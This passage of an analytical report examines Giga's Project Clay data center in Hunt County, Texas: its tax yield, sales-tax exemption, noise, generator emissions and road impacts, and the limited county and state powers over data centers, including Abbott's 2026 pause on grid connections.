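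School taxes that repay building debt mostly stay in the district. If 70 cents of the assumed $1.20 school tax rate is for operations and 50 cents is for debt, about $2.7 million of Project Clay's school tax would mainly save the state money. The remaining $1.9 million would help pay for school buildings or allow a lower tax rate. Local governments and taxpayers would keep about $4.4 million of the $7.07 million in the table.

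Depreciation would also reduce the tax, because electrical and cooling equipment loses value as it ages. If the taxable value of the whole site started at $384 million and fell each year by 5 percent of that amount, the tax would average about $5.5 million a year over ten years at the rates in the table. An average of $7.2 million would require a starting value of about $505 million. Giga may have ignored depreciation, or it may expect the site to cost more than the filing states. Other developers' costs also suggest a higher figure.

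The tax could also be higher than Giga says. The county's appraisal district values property at its full market value on 1 January (Ownwell, 2026), and an appraiser who valued Project Clay by its rent could put its value well above the building cost. A $900 million valuation, based on Blackstone's benchmark for sites with top-rated tenants, would mean a tax of about $16.6 million, though Giga would almost certainly contest that valuation.

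The January date also delays tax revenue. If Project Clay opens in spring 2027, it will still be unfinished on 1 January of that year, so local bodies can first tax the complete site in 2028.

State limits on county revenue are a smaller concern. Texas counties generally need voter approval to raise their revenue by more than 3.5 percent above a baseline. My Neighborhood News reported that officials in Caldwell County, south of Austin, warned that adding several multibillion-dollar data centers to the tax roll at once could force a large cut in the tax rate and leave the county short of money for at least a year. Project Clay is much smaller, and Hunt County's 2025 rate was about 4 cents below the highest it could have set without an election.

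A county can also depend too heavily on one large taxpayer. The Olney Enterprise's *County Weighs Data Center, Solar Project in Light of Shrinking Tax Base* warns that a sudden drop in the value of one big project can destabilize a county's budget. At Project Clay, this risk would be greatest when the lease ends in 2037, or earlier if the tenant failed.

### The tenant's chips could pay more than the building

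Texas counties and school districts tax business equipment as well as buildings, and the equipment's owner pays the tax. So Giga's $7.2 million probably covers only its own property. In Community Impact's *Bastrop County grants tax abatement incentive to multibillion dollar data center* (2024), a developer likewise estimated the taxes from its project without counting those its customer would generate.

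If the tenant installs $1.5 billion of chips in 2027 and appraisers reduce their value by a fifth of the original cost each year, the chips will be worth $1.2 billion on 1 January 2028. At the rates in the table, the tax that year would be about $22 million, including $4 million for the county government. By 2031 the total would fall to about $5.5 million, unless the tenant bought new chips.

The $22 million is about 10 cents per GPU-hour sold, which is small compared with the tenant's other costs. The chips could be Hunt County's largest source of tax from the site in its first few years, but they would also be the least dependable, because the tenant can move chips much more easily than Giga can move a building.

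### Has the county given Giga a tax break?

A property tax abatement lets an owner pay less than the full tax for a set number of years, usually in return for building something. Hunt County doesn't appear to have granted one for Project Clay. The commissioners took no vote on the project at the July meeting, according to Govly, and Giga's $7.2 million is about what the full tax on the site would be. The county may have made an earlier agreement with BT Gateway Data Center LLC, but commissioners would have had to approve it in public, so it should appear in the county's minutes.

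Other counties have made different choices about tax incentives. Commissioners in Central Texas approved incentives for the developer CloudBurst after an earlier version failed in February, while Brazoria County rejected an abatement for another developer, according to The Real Deal's *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026).

A county can get something in return for a tax abatement. Hopkins County, next to Hunt, gave abatements to three solar projects in March and got an agreement for payments in lieu of taxes from each. KSST Radio's *Hopkins County Commissioners Approve New Solar Projects* (2026) also reports that three local school districts will tax the projects in full. Fixed payments can protect a county if a project's value falls, and negotiating them is one of the few ways a Texas county can influence a developer.

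### The state sales-tax exemption

Texas also exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, electricity, cooling equipment and much else. BT Gateway closely matches the main conditions for the exemption in the state tax code.

| Condition | Minimum | BT Gateway or Project Clay |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100,000 square feet | 100,000 square feet |
| Permanent jobs | 20 | 20 to 24 |
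| Investment within five years | $200 million | $384 million |
| Pay for those jobs | 120 percent of the county's average wage | $116,000 to $180,000 |
| Occupants | One | One tenant announced |

The floor area and the lower job figure exactly match the exemption's minimums. This may be partly a coincidence of round numbers, but a 95,000-square-foot building would lose the exemption, so someone probably planned the building with these rules in mind.

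The exemption is worth far more to the tenant than to Giga. On $1.5 billion of chips, it would save the tenant about $94 million, nearly a year's rent. The state would lose that revenue, which is about what Giga would pay in local tax over 13 years at $7.2 million a year. Local sales tax still applies, and SalesTaxHandbook's *Hunt County, Texas Sales Tax Rate 2026* (2026) lists the county's rate as 0.5 percent. The county could therefore receive up to $7.5 million if Texas treats the chips as bought or first used there.

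Giga is already in the exemption program, though perhaps for another site. The register in the Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas* includes a "Project Royse", effective 14 September 2026. Its owner is Giga AFM LLC, which the state now also lists as the owner of BT Gateway. Its occupant and operator is The Constant Company, LLC, which runs Vultr, a US cloud provider that rents out GPUs.

If Project Royse is Project Clay, Vultr's parent is the unnamed tenant. The owner, apparent location and date are all consistent with the two being the same project, and Vultr matches Giga's description of its customer. But Giga's website lists Project Royse as a separate 40-megawatt site that already has power, and Giga says it will operate Project Clay itself. The register gives neither an address nor a capacity, so it can't confirm whether they are the same project.

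Constant is still the best candidate for the tenant in the public record. Even if Project Royse is a separate site, the entry shows that Giga has an AI cloud customer, probably near Royse City. Neither company appears to have connected the entry to the $1 billion lease.

### What will the neighbors hear?

At the July meeting, residents raised concerns about noise, water, property values and the project's long-term effects. Giga promised to hold a town hall, but no published account shows whether it has.

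Giga says most of the sound will come from small cooling fans like those in an air conditioner, angled upward, and that a permanent sound wall and landscaping will reduce it further. This is a little too reassuring, because the chillers also contain compressors, which are likely to run hardest on hot days and nights, and the site could need 32 chillers or more. Thirty-two equally loud sources together are about 15 decibels louder than one at the same distance, and most people hear a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness.

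Another Texas developer, Emergent, estimated that noise would reach 65 to 70 decibels outdoors with all its equipment running, according to an AI-written meeting summary from Citizen Portal that doesn't give the distance. If the distance was 50 feet, the sound would fall to about 47 to 52 decibels at 400 feet, because it drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A good wall might remove another 5 to 10. Neighbors at 400 feet could probably still hear a hum on a quiet rural night, when background noise is often below 40 decibels.

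The size of the site limits how much distance can reduce any nuisance. If the 30 acres are roughly square, equipment in the middle is only about 570 feet from the nearest boundary.

The Texas Tribune reported that residents of Hood County have complained of persistent noise from Bitcoin mines. Project Clay should be quieter than an air-cooled mine, where thousands of small fans blow hot air outdoors. But it will also run day and night, and a steady hum can bother people even at a moderate volume.

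Giga's promise to stay under legal noise limits offers little protection outside a city, because Texas law presumes that a noise is unreasonable only above 85 decibels, and only after an officer or magistrate has warned whoever is making it. A sound study would be more useful, but Giga has not published one. Such a study would measure noise at the nearest homes before the site opens and again on a summer night afterward.

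### Diesel generators

Giga says its permit limits the generators to 100 hours a year and that it expects to run them for fewer than 20, mostly for testing and maintenance. That estimate is believable because Emergent told officials it typically tests its generators for about 30 minutes a month, or six hours a year.

But neighbors could hear generators for much longer than 20 hours. The earlier example of Giga's design has 28 generators. If Giga tested them one at a time, for six hours each per year, a generator would be running for 168 hours a year. Testing several together would reduce the hours but increase the noise.

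The exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. At the federal limit for large emergency diesel engines, 28 generators running at full power would emit about 13 tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel in 20 hours, or 65 tons in 100 hours. Tests usually run at lower power, so they should emit less.

The limit on hours also affects the type of permit a site needs. Without a limit, regulators usually assume that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year, which would bring the total to about 326 tons. That is above the 250 tons at which a new site typically becomes a major source of pollution in areas that meet federal air standards. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told Texas legislators that residents can ask for a public meeting and a formal hearing on major permits, while minor permits allow construction without public notice. It accuses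 some developers of seeking permits in phases to stay in the minor category. Its testimony is about the industry, and nothing published shows that Giga has done this.

Giga has not said whether emergencies count toward its 100 hours. Federal rules limit emergency engines to 100 hours of testing and maintenance but let operators run them as long as necessary in an emergency. If Giga's permit works the same way, a long blackout could produce far more exhaust than its figures suggest. The generators may also run for many hours during commissioning, before the site opens.

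### Trucks and county roads

Giga promises designated truck routes, dust control and money for road repairs. Construction traffic should be lighter than at a conventional site because fewer workers will be there at once. After the site opens, 24 employees, the tenant's technicians and occasional deliveries will add very little traffic.

Factory-made modules reduce the number of deliveries, as Giga claims in Bacudo's account of the announcement, but they don't remove the heaviest traffic, which is concrete for the building. A site with 84 skids, battery units and generators, 36 pods and 32 chillers would need about 150 large loads. An 8-inch slab covering 100,000 square feet takes about 2,500 cubic yards of concrete, or roughly 250 mixer loads, however much of the data center is built in a factory.

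Heavy trucks do nearly all the traffic damage to a road. Engineers estimate that wear rises with about the fourth power of the weight on each axle, so doubling that weight causes about 16 times the damage. Rural county roads often have thin surfaces, and a few hundred heavy loads could do more harm than years of car traffic.

Giga says it will leave local roads in better shape than it found them, but it has not published a budget or a repair agreement. At the July meeting where Giga presented its plans, commissioners dissolved the county's road crew and divided its staff and equipment among the precincts, saving an estimated $331,000. If Giga's repairs fall short, the precinct around the site will have to pay for the rest.

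## What the county and the state can control

Hunt County can maintain the roads around Project Clay, but it can't decide whether the data center gets built, because Texas counties have no general power to zone, or set what owners may build on their land. The state has more control, mainly because data centers need the grid. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott used that control to pause new connections.

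### What a Texas county may regulate

A Texas county has only the powers that the legislature gives it. Cities can zone land inside their limits, but the legislature has let only a few counties zone small areas, mostly around lakes. Robert Paterson, who studies land use at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the state treats counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers". Only 12 percent of existing Texas data centers are outside city limits, but nearly half of the planned ones would be.

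Exceptions tend to be very narrow. In 2025, state representative Gerdes proposed *H.B. No. 4946*, which would let counties zone if their population fell within one of four ranges, the highest being 93,000 to 99,000. Hunt County had 99,956 people at the 2020 census, so it would have been over the limit by fewer than 1,000. The bill does not appear to have become law.

Counties do have some narrower powers that bear on a data center.

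| Power | What the county can do | At Project Clay |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Set weight limits, approve driveways and negotiate repair agreements | Giga promises repairs but has published no agreement |
| Drainage | Require permits to build in mapped flood areas | Giga says its survey found no flood hazard |
| Subdivision | Review a map of lots, streets and drainage when an owner divides land | May not apply, since large lots without new streets are often exempt |
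| Sewage | Require a permit for a septic system | Applies if the site has no sewer connection |
| Fire safety | Adopt a fire code for commercial buildings, in some counties | Commissioners discussed a code in April 2026 |
| Tax abatements | Refuse a tax break, or attach conditions to it | Giga does not appear to have asked for one |

Most of these powers let a county improve a project but not stop it, because officials generally have to approve an application that meets the rules. A county can refuse a tax abatement, however, because no developer is entitled to one. In Hood County, the county judge (the elected head of the county government) argued that negotiating a tax break might be the only leverage the county would ever have. By that logic, Hunt County has less leverage over Giga, although it gets more tax revenue.

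### Does Royse City have a say?

The site is probably outside Royse City's limits, since its address is on a county road and Giga presented its plans to the county commissioners. Land with a Royse City postal address isn't necessarily inside the city.

It is less clear whether the site is in Royse City's extraterritorial jurisdiction, the belt of land around the city. For a city of this size, the belt normally reaches one or two miles past the city limits. The city can review how owners divide land in the belt, but it can't zone that land. Since 2023, many owners have been able to remove their land from a city's belt by petition. So Royse City has little control over the site even if it is inside the belt.

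The city would gain much more control by annexing the land, but it would normally need the owner's consent. Some developers agree to annexation to get city water or other services. One of the eight data centers proposed in Hood County is now part of the city of Granbury. Giga has less reason to agree because its cooling system needs little water.

### Hunt County's request for a pause

The county's commissioners discussed their lack of authority three months before Giga presented its plans. At their session on 14 April, residents testified about large AI data centers proposed in the county, raising concerns about the environment, resource use, property values and how little they had been told. According to Govly's *Commissioners Court Regular Session 04/14/2026* (2026), the commissioners proposed a letter asking state officials to pause current data center developments until Texas had statewide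 rules and counties had authority of their own.

The commissioners probably approved the letter. Govly lists the letter, several purchases and the fire code discussion, then reports unanimous votes without giving a separate vote for each. The official minutes would show whether they did. Even if approved, a letter to the state could not bind a developer. The session took place ten weeks before BT Gateway appeared in the state's building register, so the commissioners may not have had that site in mind.

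The state does not appear to have replied publicly to Hunt County's letter. Abbott ordered a pause in August, but other counties and his opponent in the governor's race had also asked for state action, so the letter was at most a small part of the pressure on him. The county still had no authority over the project when Giga came before the commissioners on 14 July, which Govly gives as the reason they did not vote.

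Several of the objections on record in Hunt County are about other sites. A petition created on 2 April, *Reject the proposed AI/Data Center Plant in Hunt County*, opposes a project on County Road 3508. Its author lives across from the site and fears noise, constant light, higher electricity bills, depleted wells and harm to people and animals. The petition doesn't name a developer but mentions another 178 acres bought on the same road. BT Gateway is a 30-acre site on County Road 2656, so the petition is very probably about a different project.

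In May, an online commenter asked the commissioners to stop a data center in Greenville over fears of contamination, according to Citizen Portal's *Online commenter urges Hunt County to stop Greenville data center* (2026). Only the objections from the July meeting, such as those about noise and water, clearly concern Giga's site.

### What happened when Hill County tried a moratorium

Hill County, southwest of Dallas, went further than Hunt. In April its commissioners asked the state for more authority and withdrew their guidelines for tax abatements, according to The Lakelander's *Hill County commissioners act on data center concerns* (2026). On 12 May they voted 3–2 to stop data center and power plant construction in unincorporated areas for up to a year. *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban* (Lee, 2026) reported that the county faced eight possible data centers.

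RCM Hill, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres, sued in federal court on 27 May for $100 million. It argued that the county had exceeded its powers and that the moratorium threatened the company's ability to meet the state's conditions for requesting a grid connection. On 4 June, 23 days after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to repeal it. Goldenstein (2026) reported in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* that they replaced it with a checklist of requirements for developers.

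County Judge Shane Brassell still called the moratorium a success. He said that some of the less honest projects had left the county and that commissioners had gained time to learn about others. He also believed the checklist was legally sounder because it relied on powers granted by existing state laws.

The county repealed the moratorium before any judge ruled on it, so the case doesn't settle whether such a pause is legal. But a small county facing a claim this large might repeal its moratorium rather than wait for a ruling. The Hunt County government would need about 78 years to collect $100 million from its share of the tax on a $384 million building.

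Hood County tried to use a power that most counties lack. Its commissioners review development plans under a 1999 state law that lets the county protect the watershed around Lake Granbury. They twice rejected a moratorium, the first time on the day they learned that state senator Paul Bettencourt had asked the attorney general to investigate counties considering one. In March they instead cut the share of a property that buildings, parking lots and other structures could cover from 50 percent to 10 percent. Matt Long, who helped write the new rules, told The Texas Tribune that the rules were meant to be strict enough "so none of them come".

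A rule like that could have blocked Project Clay. Ten percent of 30 acres is about 131,000 square feet, and the building alone covers 100,000 if it has one story. The chillers, generators, electrical yard and parking probably wouldn't fit in the remaining 31,000 square feet. Hunt County has no known equivalent of Hood's 1999 law, and Hood's own authority is in dispute. Developers have sued Hood County twice, and both cases were pending in June.

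### Giga's proposal near Wallis

Before it broke ground in Hunt County, Giga faced organized opposition in Austin County, west of Houston, where it has proposed a 20-megawatt data center near the town of Wallis. In April, at Giga's request, Austin County's commissioners scheduled a public hearing for 26 May.

More than 200 people came to a commissioners' meeting on 27 April, according to Banner Press' *Public packs courtroom to air comments about data centers* (2026). They spoke for nearly two hours, mostly against data centers and large battery projects. The commissioners had considered a moratorium on both in February, but County Judge Tim Lapham said in May that the state doesn't give the county authority to ban something completely.

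No published account appears to give the outcome of the May hearing, so it's unclear whether the project is going ahead. It's also unclear what the commissioners were asked to approve. Texas counties must hold a hearing before they create the special zone needed for many tax abatements, which would explain why a developer might request a hearing. If Giga was seeking an abatement near Wallis, the county had a choice to make, unlike Hunt County in July.

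### What Governor Abbott paused

On 3 August, Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit all data centers seeking a grid connection before approving any more of them. According to the letter from the Office of the Texas Governor (2026), some data centers had failed to complete a required survey of their water and power use. Any project that fails to comply with the audit or state law "must be denied connection".

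The Office of the Texas Governor's public announcement, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), went further than the letter. It said the audit had to be finished "before any data center project moves forward", which sounds like a halt to construction. But three days later, according to the law firm Seyfarth, the governor's office described the directive as a pause on pending connection requests until each project passes the audit. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) also concludes that the directive is not a moratorium on development. A developer could keep building, at the risk of finishing a data center that it couldn't switch on.

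Project Clay's size doesn't exempt it. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reads the order as covering every data center in ERCOT's queue, however small. ERCOT planned to handle the projects in two groups:

- **75 megawatts and above:** ERCOT would check these projects as part of its Batch Zero group study. It postponed the study itself, although the deadline for results was still 9 April 2027.
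- **Between 25 and 75 megawatts:** ERCOT would send similar questions to projects still seeking a connection. It estimated that they totaled 8,766 megawatts.

Project Clay belongs in the smaller group if Giga's 60 megawatts is facility power, and probably in the larger one if it is IT load. In the larger group, Giga would have to wait until at least April to learn how much power it could have, unless ERCOT had already studied the site. That wait would be hard to reconcile with a spring opening, so the schedule is some further evidence that Giga meant facility power or already had its connection approved.

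Whether the pause affected Project Clay depends mainly on when Farmers and its suppliers approved the connection. If they approved it before 3 August, Giga may have had no pending request to pause; otherwise, it would have had to pass the audit first. None of the parties has published the approval date. In November, Giga was still promising a spring opening, so it evidently didn't expect a long delay, though a developer announcing a lease has an incentive to be optimistic.

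Whether the pause still holds is also unconfirmed. On 14 August, ERCOT said the audit would take several months but less than nine, so it would finish by mid-May 2027. If Project Clay were ready on 1 March and had to wait until mid-May, Giga would receive about $21 million in rent late. Foley & Lardner advise lenders to allow for open-ended delays.

The audit could also answer some open questions about Project Clay. It covers each developer's peak power use, water supply, public subsidies and controlling owners, and ERCOT plans to file a report with the commission. But the report will help only if the audit included Project Clay and the findings are given for individual sites.

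### Does Project Clay fit the next governor's priorities?

Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in November after campaigning for much tighter control of data centers. She takes office on 19 January 2027, a few months before Project Clay is due to open. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes "real protections".

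Gina Hinojosa did not think Abbott's pause was enough. In her campaign's *Hinojosa on Abbott’s Data Center Political Theater* (2026), she said it "could be for one day". On its page about data centers, her campaign predicted that Abbott would probably lift the pause on 4 November, the day after the election, but there is no clear sign that he did.

Giga has said that Project Clay fits the priorities of Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa. Her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists six of them, which can be compared with what is known about the project.

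| Hinojosa's priority | What is known about Project Clay | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, licensed union labor | Giga promises to hire local contractors but doesn't mention unions | Not shown |
| A local say in whether and how data centers come | Giga presented its plans in the month grading was due to begin, and the county had no vote | No |
| No nondisclosure agreements | Giga hasn't named its tenant or published the lease | Probably not |
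| Proof that households won't pay more | Giga says it is paying for feeds and local upgrades, but has published no proof on wider grid costs | Partly |
| No subsidies | No county tax break appears to exist, but the building matches the main conditions for the state sales-tax exemption | Probably not |
| Community water supplies come first | Giga expects to use as much water as two homes | Yes |

Giga's claim is therefore convincing on water but much less convincing on the rest. The row on nondisclosure agreements depends on how strictly Hinojosa applies her principle. Her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls for Data Center Moratorium Until Abbott Convenes Legislature* (2026) quotes a news report that describes a narrower ban, on agreements that hide water and energy use. That version might allow a confidential tenant. Giga has told residents how much water it expects to use, but its page for residents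 still doesn't say how much electricity it will use.

The clearest conflict is over the sales-tax exemption. Hinojosa particularly criticizes a 2015 law that gave the largest data centers 20-year tax breaks. BT Gateway is too small for that program and fits an older one, but her call to stop subsidies covers both. Losing the exemption could cost the tenant about $94 million on its first set of chips, unless the state had already approved the site or kept the exemption for earlier purchases.

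A moratorium on new data centers probably wouldn't stop Project Clay, which has been under construction since July. A pause on grid connections could stop it if its connection were still awaiting approval. Abbott has already ordered such a pause by letter, and Hinojosa could try the same. An executive order stopping construction on private land would be much harder to defend in court, because Texas governors have little direct power over private building outside a declared disaster.

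### What the 2027 legislature could change

Permanent changes will require action by the legislature, which meets from 12 January to 31 May. Thomas Gleeson, the chair of the Public Utility Commission, told Abbott in July that the commission would need new laws to regulate the industry more fully, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Legislators could start filing bills for the session on 9 November. It is unconfirmed whether any bill filed by early December would give Hunt County more authority or change the rules for a site of this size.

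The main dispute is over how much power to give counties. Developers want rules that stay the same after they have committed money. In Hood County, commissioners approved the plan for a data center called Fort Spunky, then revoked the approval after a local utility refused to supply water. Kevin Pratt, an executive at its developer, accused them of changing the requirements midway because of political pressure. Bettencourt similarly argues that letting each county write its own rules would create "a crazy patchwork quilt". Giga could also reasonably point out that the tax revenue is large and that some fears about water don't apply to its design.

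Residents' best argument is that they have to live beside a project they had no part in approving, often without knowing basic facts about it. The Texas Tribune found that six of the seven plans submitted to Hood County gave no estimate of power use, and two gave none of water use. A statewide rule might be more predictable, but it can't easily account for a narrow road or the distance to the nearest house.

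County officials answer to residents but lack the power to do what many of them want. Kevin Andrews, a Hood County commissioner, said he was elected to represent people's opinions but also has to follow the law and "not get the county sued".

Caldwell County's commissioners passed a resolution that supported well-designed data centers but opposed evaporative cooling that uses a lot of water. Giga's design would meet that condition, but Caldwell County can't enforce it because the resolution doesn't add to the county's powers. A law that let counties limit water use and noise, and require full plans before work starts, would address many residents' complaints without letting commissioners ban a project. It wouldn't satisfy people who don't want a data center nearby on any terms.

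New county powers would probably come too late to affect whether Project Clay gets built. Most Texas laws take effect at least 90 days after the session ends, so a new law would probably start around the beginning of September 2027. The state also often protects projects already under way from new local rules. But the site is due to operate under its first lease until 2037, and during that time the legislature could change the site's electricity charges, its obligations in a grid emergency, the taxes on new chips and the limits on noise.
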